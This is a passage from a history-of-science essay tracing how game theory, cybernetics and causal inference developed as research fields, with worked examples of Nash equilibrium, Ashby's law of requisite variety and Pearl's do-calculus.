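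One outcome dominates another if some group of players all prefer it and can secure their shares of it by themselves. A solution is a set of outcomes in which none dominates another, and every outcome outside the set is dominated by at least one inside it. For example, $(0.6, 0.4, -1)$ is outside the solution, and $(-1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ dominates it because players two and three both do better and can get their shares by teaming up. Which of the three outcomes in the solution actually occurs depends on custom or politics, which the theory does not cover. Von Neumann and Morgenstern could not prove that every game has a solution, and in 1968 William Lucas published a game that has none.

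Von Neumann and Morgenstern also restricted their analysis to zero-sum games, reducing other games to zero-sum contests between coalitions. Myerson traces the restriction to the problem of measuring preferences. Averaging over random choices makes sense only if one can measure how much a player likes each result, and economists then believed that preferences could be ranked but not measured. Von Neumann avoided the problem by treating every payoff as money passing between players, so whatever one player received, another paid. In the 1947 second edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, he and Morgenstern showed how to measure preferences from choices between gambles, but they kept the restriction even though they no longer needed it.

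### The Navy, the Air Force and Fine Hall

Funding for game theory came through linear programming, which means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several depots to several markets. George Dantzig was working on linear programming for the Air Force. In 1947 he consulted von Neumann, who saw that the mathematics was closely connected with that of two-person zero-sum games. On one of his visits to von Neumann, Dantzig also met Albert Tucker, a topologist in the Princeton mathematics department, and the Office of Naval Research soon asked Tucker to lead a project on linear programming and game theory.

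Kjeldsen's *Tucker, Albert William* dates the project's start to the summer of 1948, when the group was Tucker and two graduate students, David Gale and Harold Kuhn. The Navy paid for it until 1972. The three gave the first rigorous proof that every linear programme has a dual, a second programme built from the same data, and that if one has a finite best value, the other has the same best value. In the game above, Row's search for the highest guarantee and Column's search for the lowest are duals, and both end at 1.

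The Air Force supported the RAND Corporation, which began inside the Douglas Aircraft company just after the war and became independent in 1948. *The Role of the Cowles Commission and RAND Corporation* (Takami, 2019) describes von Neumann as a major influence on RAND's research agenda. Von Neumann was in wide demand by then, and was also taking part in the Macy meetings on cybernetics.

Martin Shubik came to Princeton as a student in 1949 because he had tried to read the book in a library in Toronto. His *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955* (2017) lists eighteen students, visitors and junior faculty who worked on some aspect of game theory there, besides von Neumann, Morgenstern and Tucker, and names a few more who were younger or came later. Many of them also worked for RAND or advised it, and Shubik considers RAND at least as important as Princeton. INFORMS's *RAND Corporation* lists three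 people he does not. The field thus grew from two people to perhaps thirty in about a decade, though this is a rough estimate based on one participant's memory and a short list, and many of these people worked mostly on other things.

### What the newcomers added

John Nash arrived as a graduate student in 1948. In November 1949 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* received a short note from him that defined an equilibrium for any number of players, with or without the zero-sum restriction. A set of strategies $\hat s$, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own. If $u_i$ is player $i$'s payoff and $\hat s_{-i}$ stands for everyone else's strategies, then for every player $i$ and every alternative $s_i$,

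$$u_i(\hat s_i, \hat s_{-i}) \ge u_i(s_i, \hat s_{-i}).$$

Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, if players may mix. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any combination of mixed strategies and find each player's best replies to the others. This gives a set of new combinations.
2. A mixture of best replies is also a best reply, so the set has no holes. And if a series of combinations and best replies to them settles down to a limit, the limit is a best reply too.
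3. Shizuo Kakutani had proved in 1941 that under these conditions at least one combination must belong to its own set of best replies.
4. In that combination everyone is already replying as well as possible to everyone else, so it is an equilibrium.

The definition made sense of games that zero-sum theory handles badly. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at RAND devised such a game, and Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners. If both confess, each pays a fine of 1, and if both deny, they go free. If only one confesses, the confessor receives a reward of 1 and the other pays a fine of 2. Confessing is better by 1 whatever the other prisoner does, so the only equilibrium is for both to confess, although they would be better off if both denied. In von Neumann's approach the prisoners could form a coalition and agree to deny.

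Myerson has a good explanation of why von Neumann missed this. Von Neumann had stated his theorem as an equality between what two players can each guarantee, which has no obvious meaning with three players or without a fixed total. It is equally correct to describe Row's 0.6 and Column's 0.5 as best replies to each other, and that description also works for those other games. Von Neumann already knew all the mathematics Nash needed. He also did not much like Nash's result. Shubik recalls telling him on a train in 1952 that it might be valuable in economics, and von Neumann replying that a cooperative theory made more social sense.

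The group also developed the cooperative theory he preferred. Lloyd Shapley found a way to give each player a single fair share, the player's average contribution over all the orders in which a coalition could assemble. For example, Ann might have two votes on a committee where Bob and Carol have one each and a motion needs three. Ann brings the total to at least three in four of the six possible orders, so she has two-thirds of the power with half of the votes. Shapley and Shubik published this way of measuring voting power in 1954. Nash gave a theory of bargaining between two people, Harold Kuhn reworked the description of games with several moves, and RAND researchers studied duels and games that change from round to round.

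### Forty years to reach economics

The economists across campus were not impressed. Jacob Viner liked to ask how a theory that could not even solve chess could help with economic life, which is much more complicated. Morgenstern's graduate seminar had four students. Shubik got a failing grade on a term paper that the journal *Econometrica* had accepted.

Uptake was not much faster elsewhere. Giocoli (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, reports that between 1966 and 1983 other publications cited Nash's note 63 times and von Neumann's 1928 paper 50 times, or around three times a year each. Game theory became standard in economics textbooks only from about 1990. Uptake therefore took about five years among young mathematicians, though many of them worked down the hall from the founders. It took more than forty years among economists, whose subject is in the title of *Theory of Games and Economic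 Behavior*.

Part of the delay was technical. Many games have several Nash equilibria, some of which rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Between 1965 and 1975, Reinhard Selten worked out how to exclude these. The theory also could not easily handle players who begin with different knowledge. John Harsanyi solved this in 1967–68 by adding an imaginary first move in which chance assigns each player a "type", such as a buyer who values a painting highly or one who doesn't. Each player sees their own type but knows only the probabilities of the other players' types.

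Harsanyi's method became the basis of information economics, the study of dealings in which some people know more than others. A 1948 reviewer of the book had discussed a sale with two possible buyers, one of whom knew more about prices. Following von Neumann, the reviewer analysed which coalitions would form, but left out what the better-informed buyer might reveal or conceal. Theorists returned to that question once they treated every statement as a move in the game. *Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory* (Giocoli, 2008) connects the boom of the 1980s with information economics, antitrust cases and the design of rules for markets and other institutions, and finds Harsanyi's ideas important in all three.

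Giocoli attributes the delay to postwar economists wanting to know how people arrive at an equilibrium, which Nash's published papers did not explain. Nash had offered an explanation in his thesis. He imagined a large population for each role in a game, with players drawn at random again and again, who learn from experience which strategies work best. If the average behaviour settles down, it forms an equilibrium, and nobody has to reason about anyone else. Nash left these two pages out of the 1951 article. They probably would not have persuaded most economists, but biologists later made a lot of progress with a similar idea. In his 1982 work on evolutionary games, John Maynard Smith replaced learning with inheritance, so that behaviour spreads when the animals that have it leave more offspring.

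Shubik disagrees that the uptake was slow. He compares game theory with Augustin Cournot's mathematical economics of 1838 and is struck by "how much and how fast" game theory's influence grew.

### Did the money speed the theory or steer it?

Most of the basic ideas after 1944 date from the first five or six years of military funding, but the funding may not deserve all the credit. The book had only just made such work possible, and Nash first thought of his bargaining theory in 1948 as an undergraduate, in a course on international trade. Some ideas also depended on earlier ones: the bargaining theory on the 1947 method of measuring preferences, and Harsanyi's games on Nash's equilibrium.

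Still, the growth probably helped. Nash, Shapley and Shubik lived close to each other in the Graduate College. Each tried to work out how threats affect a bargain, and they discussed their attempts until Nash found a model that worked. One student alone would have made fewer attempts. Money from Tucker's project also made Princeton a main centre for the subject. Shubik says nobody in the department minded what you worked on if a senior colleague found it interesting.

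The restriction to zero-sum games was about twenty years older than the military funding, which counts against the view that the military wanted a theory of war and so got a theory of zero-sum games. That view has some support. RAND first took up game theory for problems such as strategic bombing and fighter pursuit, in which one side's gain is plausibly the other's loss. Princeton also produced plenty of zero-sum work, which Shubik avoided because he saw little use for it in economics. But researchers with the same funders also did much to extend the theory beyond zero-sum games. Nash wrote his thesis under Tucker, and the prisoners' game came from RAND. Without a count of papers by type, nobody can say how large the zero-sum share was, but work on other games clearly grew in absolute terms.

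The funding may have harmed the theory's reputation more than its content. The Navy paid for game theory together with linear programming, and for years textbooks on operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, treated the two as almost the same subject and included only a brief chapter on zero-sum games. Economics textbooks barely mentioned game theory, so an economist who looked it up in the 1960s could easily have concluded that it was about combat and logistics.

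## Cybernetics: a network of scientists without one shared formalism

Wiener, von Neumann and Shannon all took part in cybernetics, along with well-known anthropologists, psychologists and brain scientists, yet the group never agreed on a central theorem. Cybernetics matters more to agency research than information theory or game theory does, because its founders asked what makes behaviour purposeful in an animal or a machine, which is nearly the same question agency researchers ask.

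### Purpose as the correction of errors

During the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict where a plane would be by the time a shell reached it. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the field's founding essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), to this work. The essay, which is seven pages long and has no equations, proposed to study any object by what goes into it and what comes out, leaving its internal structure aside. Its first author, Arturo Rosenblueth, was a physiologist at Harvard Medical School.

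In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A clock fails this test, even though someone designed it for a purpose, because it doesn't move towards any particular final state. A target-seeking torpedo passes. It works by negative feedback, using signals from the target to reduce its remaining error.

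A little arithmetic shows how this can go right or wrong. Suppose a hand is 10 cm from a glass, and at each step the nervous system corrects a fraction $k$ of the error $e$ that remains:

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t$$

If $k$ is 0.5, the error falls from 10 to 5 to 2.5. If $k$ is 1.5, the hand overshoots each time but still settles, with errors of 10, −5 and 2.5. If $k$ is 2.2, the errors are 10, −12, 14.4 and −17.3, so the hand swings wider each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same widening swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain, when they lift a glass to their mouths. They suggested that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback.

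Engineers already had most of the mathematics. In 1932, Nyquist published a general test for whether a feedback loop will settle or oscillate. Applying feedback to the nervous system was newer, but according to *The Ratio Club* (Husbands and Holland, 2008), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had done so in 1940.

The definition of purpose had problems that agency researchers will recognise. Rosenblueth and colleagues conceded that it was vague and "operationally largely meaningless", but kept it because they found the concept useful. The words "may be interpreted" leave the goal up to the observer, which is roughly Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint about modern definitions. The definition also relies on signals from the goal, so it doesn't easily cover a mouse that searches a maze with no cheese in it. And Rosenblueth and colleagues first suggested that all purposeful behaviour needs negative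 feedback, then gave examples without it, such as a snake that strikes too fast to correct its aim. Counting what the snake saw before it struck as feedback would reconcile the two, but then "feedback" would cover almost any use of the senses.

Wiener later wrote that he and Rosenblueth had known the paper could only be a statement of a programme. The paper contains a definition but no theorem that outsiders could extend, so it did not found a formal field.

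### Neurons as logic

In the same year, the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts took the opposite approach and modelled the inside of the brain. Their idealised neuron either fires or doesn't. It fires if enough of its inputs have just fired and no inhibiting input has. A neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if either is enough. An inhibiting input supplies "not". To compute "A or B but not both", one neuron can detect A without B, another B without A, and a third can fire if either of those does.

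Karl Müller's *A Period of High Trans-Disciplinarity, 1948–1958* notes that the model drew heavily on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's system of logic. Hutchinson's *“Nerve center” of the cybernetic world* quotes von Neumann's summary of the result: a suitable finite network can do anything one can describe completely and unambiguously in words. People outside the team could build on this theorem, but it concerns what networks can compute and does not mention goals. It also has little in common with the mathematics of feedback, which describes continuously varying quantities, such as the distance from a hand to a glass. Cybernetics therefore began with two small teams, five people in all, and two kinds of mathematics.

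### The Macy conferences

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation paid for the ten conferences that brought these people together between March 1946 and April 1953. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the series lists 21 core members and one guest at the first meeting. They included mathematicians, engineers and physiologists, but also the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, a psychoanalyst, a sociologist and a philosopher. The number of guests rose to nine in 1952, and going by these lists, attendance never rose much above thirty. McCulloch chaired all ten conferences. Frank Fremont-Smith, who organised the series for the foundation, hoped it would help unify the sciences.

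The members had trouble even with vocabulary. They spent part of the second conference trying to clarify "field" and "Gestalt", two terms from the psychology of perception, and mostly found that they disagreed. So they invited Wolfgang Köhler, a founder of Gestalt psychology, who came to the fourth conference. Pitts and McCulloch told him his theory had no empirical basis, and one member was so upset by his reception that she threatened to resign. At the first conference, the physiologist Ralph Gerard had objected that the brain works more with continuous quantities than with on-off signals. He made much the same point at the seventh, four years later, and it started another frustrating argument.

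One dispute ended cleanly because, unlike most of the group's disagreements, it rested on a calculation that could be checked. In 1949 von Neumann, who was absent, sent a message claiming that the brain has too few neurons to account for human abilities, so something inside each neuron must also contribute. This pleased the physiologists and threatened McCulloch and Pitts's model. Pitts then showed that von Neumann had made a mistake in his calculation, which ended the debate.

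Von Neumann had also wanted a geneticist in the group and chose Max Delbrück, who came once, in 1948. Delbrück later called the meeting "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". But he said this in the 1960s, and the first day of the conference he attended was entirely about language, so his remark should not be taken as a verdict on all ten conferences. The historian Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions into his own categories, none of which made up as much as a third of the total. Of 54 discussions, 17 concerned logic machines as models of brains and computers, 11 human communication, 7 comparisons of organisms with machines, 7 neurosis and mental illness, and 4 information theory.

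Wiener and von Neumann stopped attending after the seventh conference, in 1950. At the ninth, McCulloch complained about clashing schedules and the secrecy of some members' projects, including von Neumann's. In the early 1950s Wiener broke off relations with McCulloch, Pitts and their colleagues, which biographers attribute to a family quarrel rather than a scientific disagreement. The split separated the person most identified with feedback from the people who worked on neurons. This is a disadvantage of a small network, since in a larger field someone else could have kept the two sides in contact.

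At the last conference, McCulloch reported strong arguments against his and Pitts's account of how the brain recognises shapes and musical chords. He also had to summarise what the members had agreed on in ten meetings. He wrote that they had learned to know one another better and "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

### The Ratio Club

In July 1949 John Bates, a neurologist at the National Hospital for Nervous Diseases in London, proposed a dining club for people who "had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book appeared". He banned professors because he thought their seniority would inhibit argument. The club had 21 members, including Ashby and Alan Turing, and most studied the brain. Bates noted with apparent satisfaction that there were no sociologists. The club had no outside funding, and each member paid about five shillings an evening, plus drinks.

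The Ratio Club had a narrower subject, younger members and fewer disciplines than the Macy group, but it did not arrive at a common theory either. In 1950 Ashby circulated 28 questions for discussion, including whether the members could agree on definitions of feedback and stability that would apply to every kind of system. The members talked about writing a book together, similar to *Cybernetics* "but somewhat tidier", and never wrote it.

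By December 1951, half or more of the members had missed each of the last three meetings, for mundane reasons. Those who lived outside London got home in the middle of the night, and one had to use annual leave to attend. One remedy Bates proposed was doubling the membership. The club instead held fewer, longer meetings, which Husbands and Holland think largely solved the problem. It met regularly for another three years, and surviving members remembered it with great enthusiasm.

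### Ashby's law of requisite variety

Ashby attended one Macy conference, in 1952, where he presented his homeostat, a machine made of four connected magnets. If a disturbance pushed it out of its stable range, it changed its own internal settings at random until it was stable again. Bigelow was unimpressed and called it perhaps "a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what" (quoted in Müller 2000, *A Brief History of the BCL*).

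Four years later, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) published a theorem about all regulators, however they are built. For example, suppose a dial has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and starts at 0. A disturbance turns it forward by 0 to 7 steps. The regulator detects this and can then turn the dial forward by another 0, 2, 4 or 6 steps, passing from 7 to 0 if necessary. It can always bring the dial to 0 after an even disturbance and to 1 after an odd one, which reduces eight possible outcomes to two.

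No cleverer rule could reduce them to one:

1. If the regulator gives the same response to two different disturbances, the dial ends in two different places.
2. So if the regulator is to allow only $m$ outcomes, it can use each response for at most $m$ disturbances.
3. Four responses then cover at most $4m$ disturbances. There are eight to cover, so $m$ must be at least 2.

In general, $r$ disturbances and $c$ responses leave at least $r/c$ outcomes. Ashby measured variety by the logarithm of the number of possibilities, as Hartley had measured information. If $V_D$, $V_R$ and $V_O$ are the varieties of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes, then

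$$V_O \ge V_D - V_R.$$

For the dial, this is 3 bits minus 2 bits, or 1 bit, which means two outcomes. To control more, a regulator needs more possible responses and enough information about the disturbance to choose between them.

The law assumes that different disturbances would have different effects if the regulator always did the same thing, but often they wouldn't. A house with thick walls stays at much the same temperature through many changes in the weather. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complex environment only by increasing or decreasing its random movement. Subtracting another term for this passive buffering repairs the inequality, but then the law restricts a regulator only as far as we can measure the buffering.

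Principia Cybernetica Web adds that some people would call this the only successful principle of cybernetics. It is the closest the field came to passing the test for a formal field, and counting it would make the time to formalism thirteen years from the 1943 essay, or sixteen from Ashby's 1940 work. But it was hardly central to the whole subject, since neither McCulloch and Pitts's networks nor Wiener's method of prediction depends on it. The law also limits only how well a system can pursue a goal that somebody else has specified, and does not explain where goals come from. It would be the same if the regulator had kept the dial at 4 and 5.

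### Von Foerster's laboratory at Illinois

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, edited the Macy proceedings and wanted to continue the work. In January 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, and Ashby became a professor there in 1961. The laboratory's early machines imitated the senses. One, the numa-rete, used an array of photocells to count the objects placed on top of it.

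The laboratory depended on outside funding. Of the 25 grants that Müller lists, 15 came from the US Air Force. Just over a hundred authors wrote its publications, averaging six works each, on subjects including mathematics, medicine, linguistics, music and dance. The range of subjects widened over time, which Müller thinks created chances for innovation but risked leaving the laboratory without an identity or a core competence.

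The laboratory's hundred authors worked in separate groups rather than as one team. The Chilean biologist Humberto Maturana, who was a guest there, could not remember anything one would call a laboratory meeting. Von Foerster talked to each group and understood them all, but the groups did not all understand each other. According to Müller, an analysis of who cited whom confirms this pattern. Adding people to such an arrangement produces more separate projects and more work for the person who links the groups.

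The laboratory's funding ran out quickly. After 1969 a law known as the Mansfield Amendment limited military research funding to work with direct military applications, and the laboratory's work had none. At about the same time the Air Force dissolved the office that had supported much of that work. Only two of the 25 grants began after 1969. Müller's *The End of the Biological Computer Laboratory* prints a letter from August 1972 in which von Foerster says he is paying the one remaining assistant himself. He retired in the mid-1970s and the laboratory closed.

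### Diluted, outspent or absorbed?

Breadth harmed the Macy group, but the founders chose that breadth themselves. The group had no shared method for settling arguments between a psychoanalyst and a logician. It was about as broad in March 1946 as it ever became, and it hardly grew. Its members had never agreed on a central problem that newcomers could distract them from, so it is a poor example of a field diluted by popularity. People who think popularity harmed cybernetics can still cite warnings from the time, including two from members of the group. In 1950 Gerard complained about inflated claims and publicity, after *Time* and other magazines had written about the group. In 1952 Bigelow warned the social scientists that they were too fascinated by mathematics. In 1956 Shannon warned about the fashion for information theory.

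Another explanation is that cybernetics lost funding to other fields and had less successful labels for its work. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from 1956. Von Foerster's circle promoted "bionics" for partly similar work, but Müller concedes that "artificial intelligence" was the more successful label. Hutchinson writes that the field was dissolving anyway as research money went to computer science, robotics, cognitive science and AI, fields that put cybernetic ideas to more immediate use. When von Foerster's group proposed a public question-answering system in the early 1970s, one anonymous reviewer, who seemed to know the AI projects at MIT well, found the proposal too incredible to describe.

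This explains the end of the laboratory much better than the lack of a theory does. The Macy conferences ended three years before artificial intelligence had a name and long before the Mansfield Amendment. For its first twelve years, the laboratory had generous funding for basic research and a director who let people do what they liked. More of the same funding would probably have produced more machines and more publications on more subjects.

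The best-supported claim is that cybernetics succeeded by dissolving into other fields. John Westcott, a Ratio Club member who had spent a year in Wiener's laboratory, did some of the earliest work on controlling systems in the presence of noise and became a professor of control engineering. William Hick, another member, found that the time people take to make a choice grows with the logarithm of the number of options. Horace Barlow used information theory to study vision and said that much of his later work came from the club's evenings. Holland and Husbands (2011), in *The origins of British cybernetics*, conclude that the club influenced disciplines through the members who worked in them. Xiong and Proctor (2018), in *Information Processing*, name cybernetics, information theory and statistics as the three main sources of modern cognitive psychology.

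Some of this would have happened without any movement. Bates wrote in 1952 that biologists who had worked with engineers during the war already knew these ideas and would not acknowledge any particular debt to Wiener. Control engineers used feedback before cybernetics existed, and Shannon developed information theory on his own. But Barlow probably would not have learned information theory so early without a club where a mathematician explained it to biologists.

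The new fields adopted the tools of cybernetics but mostly dropped its question about purpose. As Xiong and Proctor describe it, a control loop compares the present state with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. A higher-level system usually supplies the reference value, as a person sets a thermostat, and that system may get its own reference value from a system above it. But the top system has nothing above it to set its value, and control theory does not explain what it would mean for that system to have a goal.

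## Causal inference: separate small groups over several decades

Between 1921 and 1995, a geneticist, several economists, a statistician at a testing company, a physician, a computer scientist and some philosophers each worked out part of the theory of causal inference, often without having heard of each other. They all wanted to know what would happen to one quantity if somebody changed another, whereas the small groups in cybernetics wanted to explain different things.

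A randomized experiment can answer that question. If a coin toss decides who gets a drug, the treated and untreated patients will be alike on average in every other way, so a difference in recovery must come from the drug or from chance. Causal inference is mostly about what researchers can conclude when they can't assign treatments at random.

### Wright, Neyman and Haavelmo

Sewall Wright, a geneticist at the US Department of Agriculture, published a method called path analysis in 1921. He drew arrows from causes to effects, gave each arrow a strength, and calculated the correlations that the diagram implied. Suppose $X$ affects $Y$ with strength $a$, $Y$ affects $Z$ with strength $b$, and nothing else connects them. If all three are on a standard scale, the correlation between $X$ and $Z$ is $ab$. Wright could also calculate the strengths from the correlations. Critics objected that correlations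 cannot establish causes. Wright replied that he combined correlations with causal assumptions, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl recounts in an interview, *Causal Inference* (Pearl, 2022).

In his 1923 doctoral thesis, the Polish mathematician Jerzy Neyman introduced a different notation for experiments. He gave each unit, such as a plot of land, one outcome for every treatment it might receive, although an experimenter sees only one of these outcomes. The relevant part of the thesis did not appear in English until 1990.

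The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo approached the problem through economic models in 1943. Consumption $y$ depends on income $x$, but income also depends on consumption, because one person's spending is another's income:

$$y = ax + \varepsilon_1, \qquad x = by + \varepsilon_2.$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms stand for everything the model leaves out. Because consumption and income influence each other, $a$ is not the slope of a plot of consumption against income. Haavelmo explained that $a$ describes an imagined experiment in which a government sets income and watches consumption. To predict the result, he changed the equation that determines income and kept the other. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, considers this step the basis of every method of causal inference now in use. The Cowles Commission, a private institute for mathematical economics,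 developed Haavelmo's ideas around 1950, mostly for linear equations. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold simplified Haavelmo's step by deleting the equation that determines a variable and fixing the variable's value.

### Potential outcomes

In 1974, Donald Rubin extended Neyman's notation to nonexperimental data. He had learned the notation in a Harvard class on randomized experiments in 1968 and did not know that Neyman had invented it. By then he was working at the Educational Testing Service, a company in Princeton that makes exams. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (Li and Mealli, 2014), he says that he advised the company on its problems instead of teaching, and that the job otherwise left him "tremendous freedom". Shannon had similar freedom at Bell Labs.

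In this framework, patient $i$ has two potential outcomes, $Y_i(1)$ with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ without it. The treatment's effect on that patient is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. One of the two outcomes is always missing, so Rubin treated causal inference as a missing-data problem. Researchers can still estimate average effects if they know enough about why some patients got the treatment and others didn't.

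For example, suppose half of 200 patients have a severe form of a disease, and doctors treat 80% of the severe cases but only 20% of the mild ones.

| | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| **Mild** | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| **All** | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 72 (72%) |

Treated patients recover less often than untreated patients overall (58% against 72%), but their recovery rate is ten points higher both among severe patients and among mild ones. The overall comparison is misleading because most treated patients were severe cases to begin with. Severity is a confounder, meaning it affects both who gets the treatment and who recovers.

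Adjusting for severity means comparing the recovery rate if all 200 patients were treated with the rate if none were. Half the patients have severe cases and half have mild ones. With treatment, 50% of the severe cases and 90% of the mild cases would recover, or 70% overall. Without it, 40% of the severe cases and 80% of the mild cases would recover, or 60% overall. The treatment therefore raises recovery by ten percentage points.

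This calculation assumes that among patients whose illness was equally severe, the doctors' choice was unrelated to $Y_i(1)$ and $Y_i(0)$. Rubin's followers call this assumption ignorability. It would be false if doctors also favoured younger patients, who recover more easily. We couldn't tell from the table whether they did.

Adjusting also becomes impractical with many characteristics, since ten yes-or-no characteristics divide patients into 1,024 groups. In 1983 Rubin and his former student Paul Rosenbaum showed that it is enough to compare patients who had the same probability of treatment given their characteristics. They called this probability the propensity score.

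### Treatments that change over time

James Robins came to causal inference as a physician. He co-founded an occupational health clinic at Yale and testified in workers' compensation cases, where people asked him whether chemicals had "more probably than not" caused a worker's illness. He took statistics classes to find out and learned that statisticians did not discuss the question. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, date his work on treatments that change over time to 1982 and his main paper to 1986.

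One of their examples is an HIV patient who may get a drug at a first visit, has an immune cell count, and then may get the drug again. The count influences the second decision, so researchers need to adjust for it. But the first dose influences the count, so ordinary adjustment would hide part of the drug's benefit. Robins solved this with what he called the g-formula. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two treatments, $l$ is the cell count and $y$ is survival, then the probability of survival under a fixed plan is

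$$\sum_l P(y \mid a_1, l, a_2)\,P(l \mid a_1).$$

Suppose 60% of patients have a high count after a first dose. Among those who also get the second dose, 90% survive if their count was high and 50% if it was low. Giving everyone both doses would save $0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 74\%$. The formula weights each count by how common it is after the first dose, not by how common it is among the patients whom doctors chose to treat again. It works only if the researchers have recorded everything that both influenced the doctors' decisions and predicts survival.

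Robins's only degree was in medicine, and his unusual notation made the 1986 paper hard to read. After many rejections, his work on this problem first appeared in a major statistics journal in 1992.

### Causal graphs and the do-operator

In the early 1980s Clark Glymour, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, wondered whether a computer could find all the causal diagrams that fit a set of data. He recruited three graduate students, Kevin Kelly, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes. In *Computation and Causation*, Scheines recalls bringing Glymour a conjecture two or three times a week. Glymour would produce a counterexample, and they would spend most of an hour trying to agree on the arithmetic, which persuaded them to write a program. They couldn't check every diagram, because nine variables allow more than $4 \times 10^{21}$ of them.

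The team nearly broke up when the students were about to graduate. In 1984 Carnegie Mellon University asked Glymour to start a philosophy department, because the honour society Phi Beta Kappa would not grant the university a chapter without one. Glymour writes in *An Academic Biography*, a memoir for the university, that he took the job so he could hire his students and continue working with them. All three eventually joined him.

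In 1988 the group learned of the work of Pearl, who ran a computer science laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Pearl and his students had been building Bayesian networks, diagrams that help a computer reason about uncertain evidence, such as a patient's symptoms. Their most useful tool was d-separation, a rule for telling from a diagram which variables give no information about each other once certain others are known. If $X$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, then $X$ gives no further information about $Z$ once $Y$ is known. If $X$ and $Z$ are separate causes of $Y$, they start out unrelated but become related once $Y$ is known. For example, a burglary and an earthquake can both set off an alarm. When the alarm rings, news of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely.

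Pearl had thought of these diagrams as statistical, although their arrows ran from causes to effects. The Carnegie Mellon group combined his diagrams with their own work on causation and published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1993). Pearl also turned to causation and set out his own theory in *Causal diagrams for empirical research* (1995).

Pearl's notation separates seeing from doing. $P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{treated})$ is the recovery rate among the patients who happened to get the treatment. $P(\text{recovery} \mid do(\text{treated}))$ is the rate if someone treated everybody. In the diagram for the example above, severity has arrows to treatment and to recovery, and treatment has an arrow to recovery. The do-operator deletes every arrow into treatment, because severity no longer decides who gets it. This is Strotz and Wold's deletion applied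 to a picture. If $x$ is treatment, $s$ severity and $y$ recovery, the two rates are

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s \mid x) \quad\text{and}\quad P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_s P(y \mid x, s)\,P(s).$$

The two calculations differ only in the last factor. Severe cases make up 80% of treated patients, which gives 58%, and 50% of all patients, which gives 70%.

The same table can support the opposite conclusion if the diagram is different. Suppose a coin toss decided who got the treatment, doctors recorded severity a week later, and the treatment often made the disease severe. Every number in the table could stay the same, but the correct comparison would now be 58% against 72%, and the treatment would do harm. Under Pearl's back-door criterion (1993), a set of variables is suitable for adjustment if none of them is an effect of the treatment and together they block every path between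 treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment.

The do-calculus generalises this with three rules. Each applies if the diagram passes a d-separation test. The rules let a researcher drop an observation, exchange an action for an observation, or drop an action. The adjustment formula follows like this:

1. Ordinary probability splits $P(y \mid do(x))$ into $\sum_s P(y \mid do(x), s)\,P(s \mid do(x))$.
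2. Among equally severe patients, only the treatment's effect links treatment to recovery, so $do(x)$ in the first factor can become $x$.
3. Treatment does not affect severity, so $do(x)$ can disappear from the second factor.

The remaining quantities can all be estimated from the data. The rules can also work where adjustment is impossible. Suppose an unmeasured gene affects both smoking and cancer, but smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, which the gene does not affect. One can then estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, and combine the two to get the effect of smoking on cancer.

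### Questions the founders left open

Pearl did not know in 1995 whether his three rules were enough. A researcher who failed to remove the *do* might have needed a fourth rule, or the data might not have contained the answer. In 2006, two teams proved that the rules were enough. Huang and Valtorta (2006), at the University of South Carolina, showed in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that whenever the diagram and the observed data determine an effect, some sequence of the rules derives it. The other team, Pearl and his student Ilya Shpitser, extended the result to effects within subgroups in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006).

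Researchers soon extended this result to some combinations of observations and experiments. But Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash (2026), in *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability*, found that it fails when a researcher has only fragments of the data. Their example has four observed variables and three surveys, each recording a different pair of the variables. The surveys and the diagram together determine how a fourth pair must be related, but the rules cannot derive that relationship. They also noticed that nobody had given a general definition of completeness, and supplied one under which the earlier proofs still hold. Causal graphs are clearly a formal field by the test of whether strangers can extend a theory or find its limits.

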